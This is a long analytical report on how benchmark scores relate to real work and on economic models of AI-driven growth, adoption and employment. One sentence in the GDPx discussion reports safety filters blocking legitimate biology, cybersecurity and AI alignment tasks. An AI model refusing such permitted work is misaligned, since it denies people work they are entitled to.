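SWE-bench Verified scores a patch, or proposed change to the code, by running tests on it. In a real project, a maintainer also decides whether to accept the patch. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted,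 and approved only 68% of them.

Because the reviewers turned down so much good human work, METR divided the AI's approval rates by 68%, so a model whose patches they approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and about half the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had only stylistic faults, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

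Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out in a discussion of coding benchmarks that developers often write a test to confirm one particular fix, so the test may reject a different fix that works equally well. METR looked for wrongly rejected fixes on 27 issues and found one. The errors on this benchmark therefore mostly make AI look better than it is.

A gap of 24 points may amount to only a short delay. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and satisfies the maintainers on 36%. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier for time horizons, that difference equals 1.6 doublings in task length, or about six and a half months if horizons double every four months. This assumes that approval rates improve as fast as test scores. METR found that approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR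 counted only record-setting models. The study therefore can't show whether the gap is growing.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems and does not claim the models are incapable of acceptable work. On the other hand, the human patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average. Larger changes give an AI more opportunities to do something a maintainer would reject.

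### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks released a month apart in 2025 gave very different impressions of AI's ability to do paid work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations. Professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a report or spreadsheet, and supplied the files needed. Others in the same occupation then compared the AI's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 scored best at launch, with graders judging its work at least as good as the expert's 47.6% of the time.

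The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%.

Part of the difference came from the type of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many of the freelance projects involved 3D models, video, audio or architectural drawings. The projects were also longer, averaging about 29 hours of human work against seven for a GDPval task. If a project had five parts, and an AI did each acceptably 47.6% of the time, it would do all five acceptably only 2.4% of the time, which happens to match the Remote Labor Index score almost exactly. But half the freelance projects took less than about 12 hours, so length alone cannot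 explain so low a score.

Later results also suggest that length was not the main reason. By December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% on GDPval, and a model with that success rate on each of five parts would complete all five 18% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released a few weeks earlier, completed only 3.75% of the freelance projects. AI had improved a lot at office documents but not much at the other work that freelancers sell.

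GDPval scores rose further, to 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Scores on the Remote Labor Index may have risen since then too. In November the analyst Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, called completing entire remote-work projects unassisted a "high-maturity" AI capability. This suggests a completion rate above the few per cent of a year earlier, although Manus had already completed some entire projects by then. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI can work with a client whose wishes change, so even perfect scores on both would not show that an AI could do all of a freelancer's job.

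Newer tests of professional work still give very different results. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that GDPval is inadequate for today's models because OpenAI designed it before agents were in common use. On their own benchmark, the best model scored 12% in early November, and nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. But they looked for tasks too hard for frontier models to solve reliably, so the low score reflects that choice as well as the models' ability. Safety filters also lowered some scores by blocking work in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment that the models might have been able to do.

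These percentages don't measure the share of the economy that AI could automate. GDPval comes closest to a sample of occupations, but it tests only selected tasks within them. If a forecaster used one of these scores as the threshold for human-level AI, the predicted date would depend heavily on how hard the benchmark's designers made the tasks.

### Workers' judgements of thousands of tasks

The MIT study by Mertens and colleagues of workplace tasks, mentioned earlier, covers a much wider range of jobs. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. For 6,648 of these tasks, they collected 12,078 realistic examples and had five of 41 models attempt each one. People with experience of the job rated the results from 1 to 9 by how a manager would probably see them. A score of 7 meant the work was barely good enough to use without changes.

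Across all the models, 60% of results met that standard. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models improved from about 60% to 70% on 90-minute tasks.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length, a tenfold increase in length lowers its success rate to about 53%. On the example time-horizon curve with a slope of 0.6, the same increase would lower it to 17%. This may be because mistakes in a workplace document are often independent, while a mistake early in a program can break everything that depends on it. Errors in the workers' estimates of how long the tasks take would also make the curve look flatter than it is.

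Because the curve is flat, a model's time horizon can grow quickly while its reliability improves slowly. Doubling a task's length reduces the log-odds of success by only 0.08, and the best models' log-odds rose by about 0.03 a month, so they needed only 2.7 months of progress to do tasks twice as long with the same success rate. Yet their failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. A forecaster who saw only the doubling time would conclude that AI was improving faster at office work than at software, while the failure rate alone would suggest slow progress.

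For an employer, the failure rate may matter more. It would fall from 30% in late 2025 to 15% in early 2028, and reach 1% only between 2036 and 2039. Mertens and colleagues consider these projections optimistic because they assume progress continues at the same pace. But their data end before the further acceleration that METR and others have reported, so the dates could also be too late.

The ratings measure the quality of text more than the ability to do a job. Each model received a written description containing the information it needed, whereas an employee often has to find that information or realise it is missing. The raters also had no money at stake, and a client who must pay for a document and rely on it might be less forgiving.

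### Context and judgement

Epoch AI has tried to include this missing context by testing models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require a model to gather context and use several tools. They graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% of the marks.

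In February, Anson Ho of Epoch tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. The much higher scores since then aren't comparable with that result, because Ho counted only whole tasks, while the newer tests give marks for partial success. An AI that did two-thirds of every task correctly would score 67% on the newer tests and might still score zero on Ho's. How useful it would be depends on whether a person could finish the remaining third quickly.

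AI companies have internal data on how well models do the work that staff actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours mentioned earlier. If that corresponds to a 50% time horizon of somewhat under three hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks is roughly 15 times as long. The difference is larger at 80% success. Naam infers from index scores that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, so the companies' estimates are about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

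These comparisons probably exaggerate the gap. Naam's lower ratios of 33 and 41, given earlier, are fairer because they use index scores for the same models. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. If 15% were, a model that solved all the rest would succeed on only 85%, and its 80% horizon would be very short however capable it was. Researchers may also delegate work when they are unsure how to do it themselves, which would make the tasks harder than typical tasks of the same length.

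It is also unclear whether AI performance on real work is improving as fast as test scores. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in the seven months to October. With a slope of 0.6, that equals 1.75 doublings of the horizon, or one every four months, which is close to METR's rate. This conflicts with the much slower growth that Naam found in OpenAI's 80% horizon. The two calculations use different periods and levels of reliability, and neither follows a fixed set of tasks. If researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved, both calculations understate progress.

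Some work depends on judgement that nobody has found a good way to score automatically. METR's November 2026 update included two such tasks. In the first, the evaluation-design task mentioned earlier, the models produced nothing that METR's staff found useful. In the second, according to Newsroom America, models assessed philosophical arguments worse than people did. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless describe the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly.

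METR (2026) found a similar contrast within a single model. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no earlier public model had. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to use and which information to prioritise. Choosing the wrong measure can make research useless even if every later step is done correctly.

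These tests are small, and that result partly reflects the taste of METR's staff, who decided what counted as a useful evaluation. But managers and clients judge much professional work in the same way. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone depends on this kind of judgement, so weak results here are more relevant to that forecast than another high score in mathematics.

### Reliability over many steps

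An AI that is nearly always right can still be bad at long projects. If a project has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is pⁿ. With 100 steps at 99% each, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
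|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the error rate falls tenfold, a project can be ten times as long with the same overall reliability. On a benchmark of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial, but it would raise the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. A test score near the top of its range can therefore understate progress on real work as well as overstate ability.

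Agents do better than this calculation implies if they correct their own mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, so an early mistake doesn't have to ruin the final result. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%. If it fixes only half, the chance is 61%.

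Self-correction works only when the agent can tell that something is wrong. A failed test is easy to notice, but a misunderstood client or a badly chosen research question may go unnoticed until someone else sees the result. Self-correction therefore helps most in software and mathematics, where models already do best. People rely on colleagues to catch some of these mistakes, and an AI could too, but the time colleagues spend checking its work reduces what it saves.

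An agent also completes more long projects than the formula predicts if its errors cluster in certain projects. Suppose it succeeds on every step in half its projects and on 98% of steps in the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step projects, compared with 37% if its errors were spread evenly.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Their test has 136 groups of four similar questions. They ran each question six times and used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The last column of the table shows what that chance would be if every try had the same independent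 chance of success.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 tries | Expected if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 8% |

A small difference in accuracy on one try becomes a large difference in consistency. Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column but 29 points behind in the second. Still, all the models are more consistent than they would be if their errors were independent, because they tend to fail repeatedly on the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra is right on one try 97.8% of the time and on all four tries at the same question 97.5% of the time, so repeating a question adds little risk of error.

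Models perform less consistently when a question changes slightly. Failing one question in a group of similar ones only weakly predicted failing the others, and in most groups where a top model made any mistake, just one question caused trouble. A company can therefore automate a routine job with nearly identical inputs fairly safely once someone has tested it. Automation is riskier when the details of a job keep changing, because success on one version is weaker evidence of success on the next.

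Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had failed, so these figures overstate how often models fail on simple questions in general. People using only pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions in the groups correctly, below the one-try scores of the five best models. Nobody tested how consistently the same person would answer all the variations, so the exam doesn't show that people are more reliable overall.

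It does show that models fail on different questions than people do. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, while questions about images were among the easiest for people. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with mathematics. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only three on questions about images. So a job that depends on looking at things may remain difficult for AI even after it has become highly reliable at written work.

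### A delay or a lasting difference

The gap between test scores and real work may be a delay, with models doing on real work roughly what they did on tests some time earlier. If so, a forecaster can allow for the gap by moving the forecast date later. Humanity's First Exam gives this view some support. The difference between what a model can do at least once and what it does every time fell from 16.6 points for GPT-6 Astra to 7.6 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 50.3 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 26.3 for Claude Fable 5.2. The two models in each pair came out within a few months of each other.

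The MIT results also suggest a delay. Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and Mertens and colleagues found no field where AI was close to useless at written work. Average success rates ranged from 50% in legal jobs to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the written part of the work. METR's developer trials support the same conclusion, since AI appears to have gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up within about a year.

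The other reading is that tests and paid work differ in a way that better models will not remove. Developers can train a model on anything they can score easily, so scores rise fastest on those tasks. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a student to pass an exam. METR's judgement tasks fit this reading best, along with the early contrast between GDPval, where scores rose quickly, and the Remote Labor Index, where they barely moved. Naam found that the gap inside OpenAI was widening, which would be the strongest evidence for this reading if the tasks had stayed the same.

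The two readings lead to very different forecasts. Going from OpenAI's 12-minute horizon at 80% success to a 40-hour one takes 7.6 doublings. If real work improves at the latest test rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, agents will handle week-long research tasks at that reliability in early 2029. If each doubling takes twice as long, the date is about May 2031, and the gap between tests and work will have grown by then.

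When an experienced person can recognise good work, a delay is the better-supported interpretation. The maintainers' decisions and the workers' ratings show that people can score such work even if a program cannot, and developers can use those scores in training. Human scoring is slower and more expensive than running a program, which would explain why progress lags without stopping. Developers have much less to train on for judgements whose results take years to appear, such as which research direction to pursue, and the evidence so far doesn't show that success on tests will carry over to them.

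The work that people pay for may also change as AI improves. If AI makes routine code almost free, software engineers would be paid for deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it. Tests based on today's jobs would then overstate how much of an engineer's future job AI can do, even if the scores were accurate at the time. A company could distinguish this effect from a lack of ability by giving each new model the same past assignments and having the same people judge the results.

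## From capable AI to economic disruption

The timing of economic disruption depends on more than when AI becomes able to do a job. It also depends on how quickly firms put the AI to use, how much the rest of the work limits them, and which change counts as disruption.

### Four kinds of disruption

- *Falling demand for certain workers*: employers hire fewer people, or pay them less, in some occupations or age groups, while total employment holds up.
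- *Economy-wide unemployment*: AI takes over work faster than the people who did it can find other jobs.
- *Faster productivity growth*: output per hour of work rises faster than before, with or without job losses.
- *Explosive growth*: world output grows by more than about 30% a year. At that rate it doubles in under three years, compared with 23 years at the recent rate of about 3%.

Demand for certain workers can fall long before AI reaches human level. A company that uses AI for half of what its junior programmers do may hire fewer of them, even if the AI couldn't replace any one of them. Unemployment depends on how fast the change comes as well as on what AI can do, because people need time to change occupations. Explosive economic growth would require AI to do a large share of all work, probably including physical work.

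Job losses and productivity growth can also happen separately. If AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, many of them could lose their jobs while productivity barely rises. AI could also raise productivity without putting anyone out of work, by helping people do more.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. When costs fall in a small part of the economy, a standard result gives

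rise in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on them

Acemoglu built up the two quantities from four inputs.

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, weighted by their share of the economy | 20% | Ratings of job tasks from the time of GPT-4 |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
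| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | Experiments with early chatbots |
| Labour's share of the cost of the task | About 53% | Industry data |

The first two inputs give 4.6% of tasks, and the last two give a cost saving of 14.4%. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the total to about 0.53% because he expected the remaining tasks to be harder for AI to learn.

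The 27% saving is the most clearly outdated figure. In the experiments, people used a chatbot to help with writing or customer support, whereas agents now complete some tasks alone. Todd estimates that an agent can do an hour-long coding task for $0.30 that would cost $30 from a person, a saving of 99% before the cost of checking the work. The 23% also looks too low, because a company using computer vision usually had to pay for a custom-built system, while one general model can do many kinds of office work. The exposure ratings are dated too, since they describe what people thought language models could do in 2023.

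Acemoglu's estimate depends above all on how general AI becomes. If 70% of exposed tasks were worth automating and AI saved 60% of the labour cost, the gain would be 4.5% over ten years, seven times his figure. Even if firms automated every exposed task and the labour became free, the gain would be about 11%, or roughly one percentage point a year. A much larger gain would require AI to reach well beyond 20% of the economy.

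Other economists have used the same approach with different inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's result. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025) lists estimates of 0.25–0.6 points from the OECD and 0.29 points from researchers at the European Central Bank.

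The formula is reliable only for small changes. It also leaves out new products and any speed-up in scientific research, which could be AI's largest contributions. It gives a reasonable estimate of how the chatbots of 2023 would affect that year's economy, but it is a poor guide to the effects of AI that could do most office work.

### Weak links

Economists who take such AI seriously often still expect slow growth, because the tasks that AI cannot do limit total output. Suppose a clinic employs ten people, each doing one of the ten tasks that every patient needs, and AI takes over nine of the tasks at almost no cost. The clinic can treat ten times as many patients only if the other nine people can learn the last task and do it equally well. If they do it half as well, the clinic treats 5.5 times as many. If the last task is surgery and none of them can learn it, the clinic treats no more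 patients than before. It saves nine salaries, but the economy gains only what those nine people produce elsewhere.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe the whole economy in this way. Leaving out the weights for each task's importance, their formula is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

- Y is total output.
- Yᵢ is the output of task i.
- σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

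When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. For example, if σ = 0.5 and AI raises the output of some of ten equally important tasks tenfold while the others stay the same, total output rises less than tenfold.

| Tasks improved tenfold | Total output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.1 times |
| 5 of 10 | 1.8 times |
| 9 of 10 | 5.3 times |
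| All 10 | 10 times |

Just over half of the gain comes from the last task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) therefore argues that growth will speed up only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) endorses this conclusion but accepts that AI itself will keep improving very quickly. Jones adds that harm could come before the benefits, because damage to one link can stop a whole chain. For example, AI that is superhuman only at software might help someone attack the financial system.

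Jones and Tonetti base their projections on past automation. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. In their account, switching from a person to a machine brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves at least three percentage points a year faster than the person would have. If both cost $30 an hour at first and the machine's cost then falls by 3% a year, the machine costs about $22 an hour after ten years.

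They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, meaning that incomes in the model become infinite, but not until around 2060.

The historical figures are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated and when. They call this step "heroic" and warn that the numbers may change. AI may also not follow the pattern in which a machine starts out costing as much as a person. In Todd's coding example, AI costs a hundredth as much, so the saving is immediate.

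In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of the framework but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The difference comes largely from how soon AI automates the remaining tasks. Each past machine did one kind of work, so every weak link needed its own invention, but a sufficiently general AI could remove many weak links at about the same time. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) likewise traces the wider dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

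The weak-links argument is convincing as long as there are essential tasks that AI cannot do. It gives little indication of how long that will be, and the models base this on history or on assumptions about AI. Physical work and tasks that the law reserves for people seem likely to be among the last to be automated.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) also includes bottlenecks, yet it produces far faster growth. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes the model's three linked parts.

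1. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and lets developers run more "digital workers" on the tasks it can already do.
3. Digital workers, people and capital together produce output, and the economy invests part of that output in more AI.

AI drives growth mainly because society can build AI workers much faster than it can raise and train people. In standard growth models, output grows quickly when the labour force does. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reports growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year while automation is under way.

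Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how early growth speeds up. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks.

A simplified version of GATE's formula shows how automating 30% of tasks can be enough. If AI provides unlimited labour for those tasks, and the people who did them spread out over the other 70%, each remaining task has 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as many people. If the economy needed all tasks in fixed proportions, its effective labour would rise by that factor. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, which lets the economy use more of the automated tasks in place of the others. Effective labour then rises 2.5-fold, which is 20% a year over five years. Output would rise more slowly until investment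 in buildings and machines caught up.

GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model both assume that low productivity in some tasks limits the gains from automating others. They differ mainly in how fast automation proceeds. In GATE, the speed depends on two quantities that nobody has measured: how much computing power full automation requires, and how much more that is than the amount AI needs to begin automating.

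Potlogea and Ho also tried to slow growth in the model by assuming that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors doubt whether full automation is possible, and that people whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks. With all three assumptions, the modeled economy still grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

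But GATE leaves out the time firms need to reorganise, which is the delay that matters most here. It treats a task as automated as soon as AI is capable of it and enough computing power is available. The model also assumes that software can replace people at physical work without robots, and that a single planner makes every investment decision for society's benefit. It leaves out progress in other technologies, which makes its projected growth too slow.

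Some of the model's results are plainly wrong about the present. It put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Its default forecast for 2027 was 23% growth, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. They conclude that it is unjustified to be nearly certain either that growth will explode or that it won't. That is fair, but a model so far off on current investment can show only that explosive growth is consistent with standard economics, and is little help in predicting when it would happen.

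### Why adoption takes time

American factories took decades to benefit from electricity even though the motors worked. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David describes how steam-powered factories ran all their machines from one engine, through shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced only the engine with a large electric motor, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because factories could then have one storey, with machines arranged in the order of the work. That required new buildings, and managers who knew how to use them. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors provided less than 5% of the power in factories in 1899, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

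Statistics can hide the early stages of such a change because measured productivity may fall before it rises, a pattern Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the *productivity J-curve*. Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year. For two years, ten of them retrain staff and redesign procedures around AI, and output falls to $9 million a year. Their work is a valuable investment, but official statistics mostly don't count it, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If output then rises to $12 million, productivity ends up 20% above where it began.

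Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the use of those products by individuals, and the slow restructuring of organisations around them. Fast progress in methods does little to speed up the restructuring. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, institutions need evidence that a system is safe, and much of that evidence comes only from cautious use. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that although about 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, even though they consider AI as important as electricity or the internet.

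Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and power grids, and weaker for software, where a company can test an AI's work on a copy of the system and easily undo mistakes. The figures on shallow use also predate agents that can complete hours of work on their own.

AI researchers' forecast dates for automating every task and every job are 69 years apart. This gap can't be used to estimate the lag between capable AI and economic disruption, because survey respondents were instructed to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues say that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts that instruction.

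### Why AI workers could spread faster

An AI that could do a whole remote job could use the email, documents and software that a company already gives its staff, whereas an electric motor needed a new factory. Developers can improve every copy of an AI overnight. AI can also help install itself, for example by connecting two incompatible databases. New companies that rely on AI from the start can take customers from slower ones. According to research cited in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), chatbots have already spread among workers faster than any earlier technology.

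This reply assumes AI that can do a whole job. If AI can do only some of a job's tasks, the employer has to reorganise the work around the rest, and reorganising work was the slow part of electrification. The lag therefore probably gets shorter as AI gets more capable. Forecasters who set the threshold at AI that does 30% of office tasks should allow a long lag before the full effect. They can justify a much shorter lag if their threshold is a complete digital worker.

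Computing power also limits how fast AI workers could spread. Todd estimated in the spring that all the world's AI chips could do the work of only about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities, or about 3% of the world's workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. If capacity tripled every year, it would match the whole workforce in a little over three years.

Scarcity would raise the price as well. According to Todd, one advanced chip rents for about $2 an hour and can run ten such workers, at 20 cents an hour each. If competition for chips pushed the rent up to a typical US office wage of about $50 an hour, each AI worker would cost $5 an hour. That is still a tenth of the office wage, so price alone would not stop adoption in rich countries, but at first there would be too few AI workers to meet demand. Chip rents had just risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year.

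### Jobs since ChatGPT

The clearest sign of disruption so far is among young workers in the US. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It splits occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work AI could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

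Older workers show no comparable gap, and neither does the economy as a whole. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

Several details point to AI as a cause. The fall is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it for help. The gap remains when technology companies or computer occupations are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks after adjusting for education, so a poor job market for graduates in general could explain part of it. Some of the gap also opened before ChatGPT's release. It is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.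 Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

Humlum and Vestergaard could test more directly whether AI was the cause because they knew which workers and employers in Denmark had adopted it. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that include software developers, accountants and customer support staff, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT came out, workers who used chatbots had done no better or worse in earnings or hours than similar workers who didn't, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time.

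Young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at others. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline. AI could still have contributed, because a company that hasn't adopted it may hire fewer juniors if its managers expect to need fewer soon, or if it loses business to companies that use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise similar problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters.

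The Danish records also end in December 2024, when the best models could handle only tasks that took people less than about an hour. By September 2026 the figure was around 40 hours. The Danish study is good evidence that chatbots had little effect, but it can't show what agents have done since.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. Their unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates look for work, than in the rest of the year. The summer 2026 rate was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points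 but did not change the conclusion.

This is compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a shop manager has left the exposed occupations without becoming unemployed. Together, the studies suggest that demand for young workers in exposed jobs has fallen somewhat, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. They show no sign of economy-wide unemployment.

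### Business adoption and productivity

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of US workers use AI. In Denmark, most employers in the 11 exposed occupations had some chatbot policy or programme by late 2024, and what employers did made a large difference to how much workers used chatbots. Where employers neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use and provided both a chatbot and training, 93% had used one for work and 28% used one daily.

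Even in those workplaces, only 19% of workers said that AI saved them more than an hour a day. If they each saved 1.5 hours of a 7.5-hour day and nobody else saved any time, the average saving would be 3.8% of working hours. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks. At workplaces with active programmes, 17% of users also reported new AI-related tasks, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use. Humlum and Vestergaard see this reorganisation as the early, low part of a J-curve.

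US productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Over the whole year, it rose 2.4%. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

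Little of this can be credited to AI with confidence. The faster period began three years before ChatGPT, and 2.3% is close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. The quarterly figure is also noisy. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a much lower first estimate in November. The revision raised growth over the year from 2.1% to 2.4%, a change four times the annual effect Acemoglu predicted. An effect as small as the one he predicted would be invisible in these statistics. An effect of 0.7 percentage points a year might show up after several years, but economists would still have to separate it from everything else that changed.

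Workers' pay was 52.7% of output, the lowest share since records began in 1947. We would expect a low share if AI were replacing labour, but the share had been falling for two decades before ChatGPT.

### Revenue of AI companies

Revenue is a more direct sign that AI is doing useful work, since customers pay for it. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. The overall growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

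Extrapolating any of these rates soon gives absurd results. Potlogea and Ho estimate the total pay of the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year. If, for illustration, the companies together earned $100 billion a year, their revenue would have to grow 500-fold to match that.

| Growth per year | Time until revenue equals all the world's pay |
|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 5.3 years |
| 4.7-fold | 4.0 years |
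| 8-fold | 3.0 years |

Starting from $50 billion would add only four months to the fastest case and seven to the slowest. So within a few years, either revenue growth must slow sharply or AI must take over a large part of the world's paid work. Unless the economy is growing explosively, the trend can't continue much past that point, because customers can't spend more on AI than the economy produces.

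It will probably slow well before then. Todd doubts that Anthropic can keep growing at its early 2026 pace because there isn't enough computing power to serve the customers. Competition could also hold revenue down while use keeps rising, since prices for a given level of ability have been falling fast. And revenue doesn't measure how much AI adds to the economy. A company that spends $1 million on AI and cancels $1 million of other software has increased AI revenue without producing anything more.

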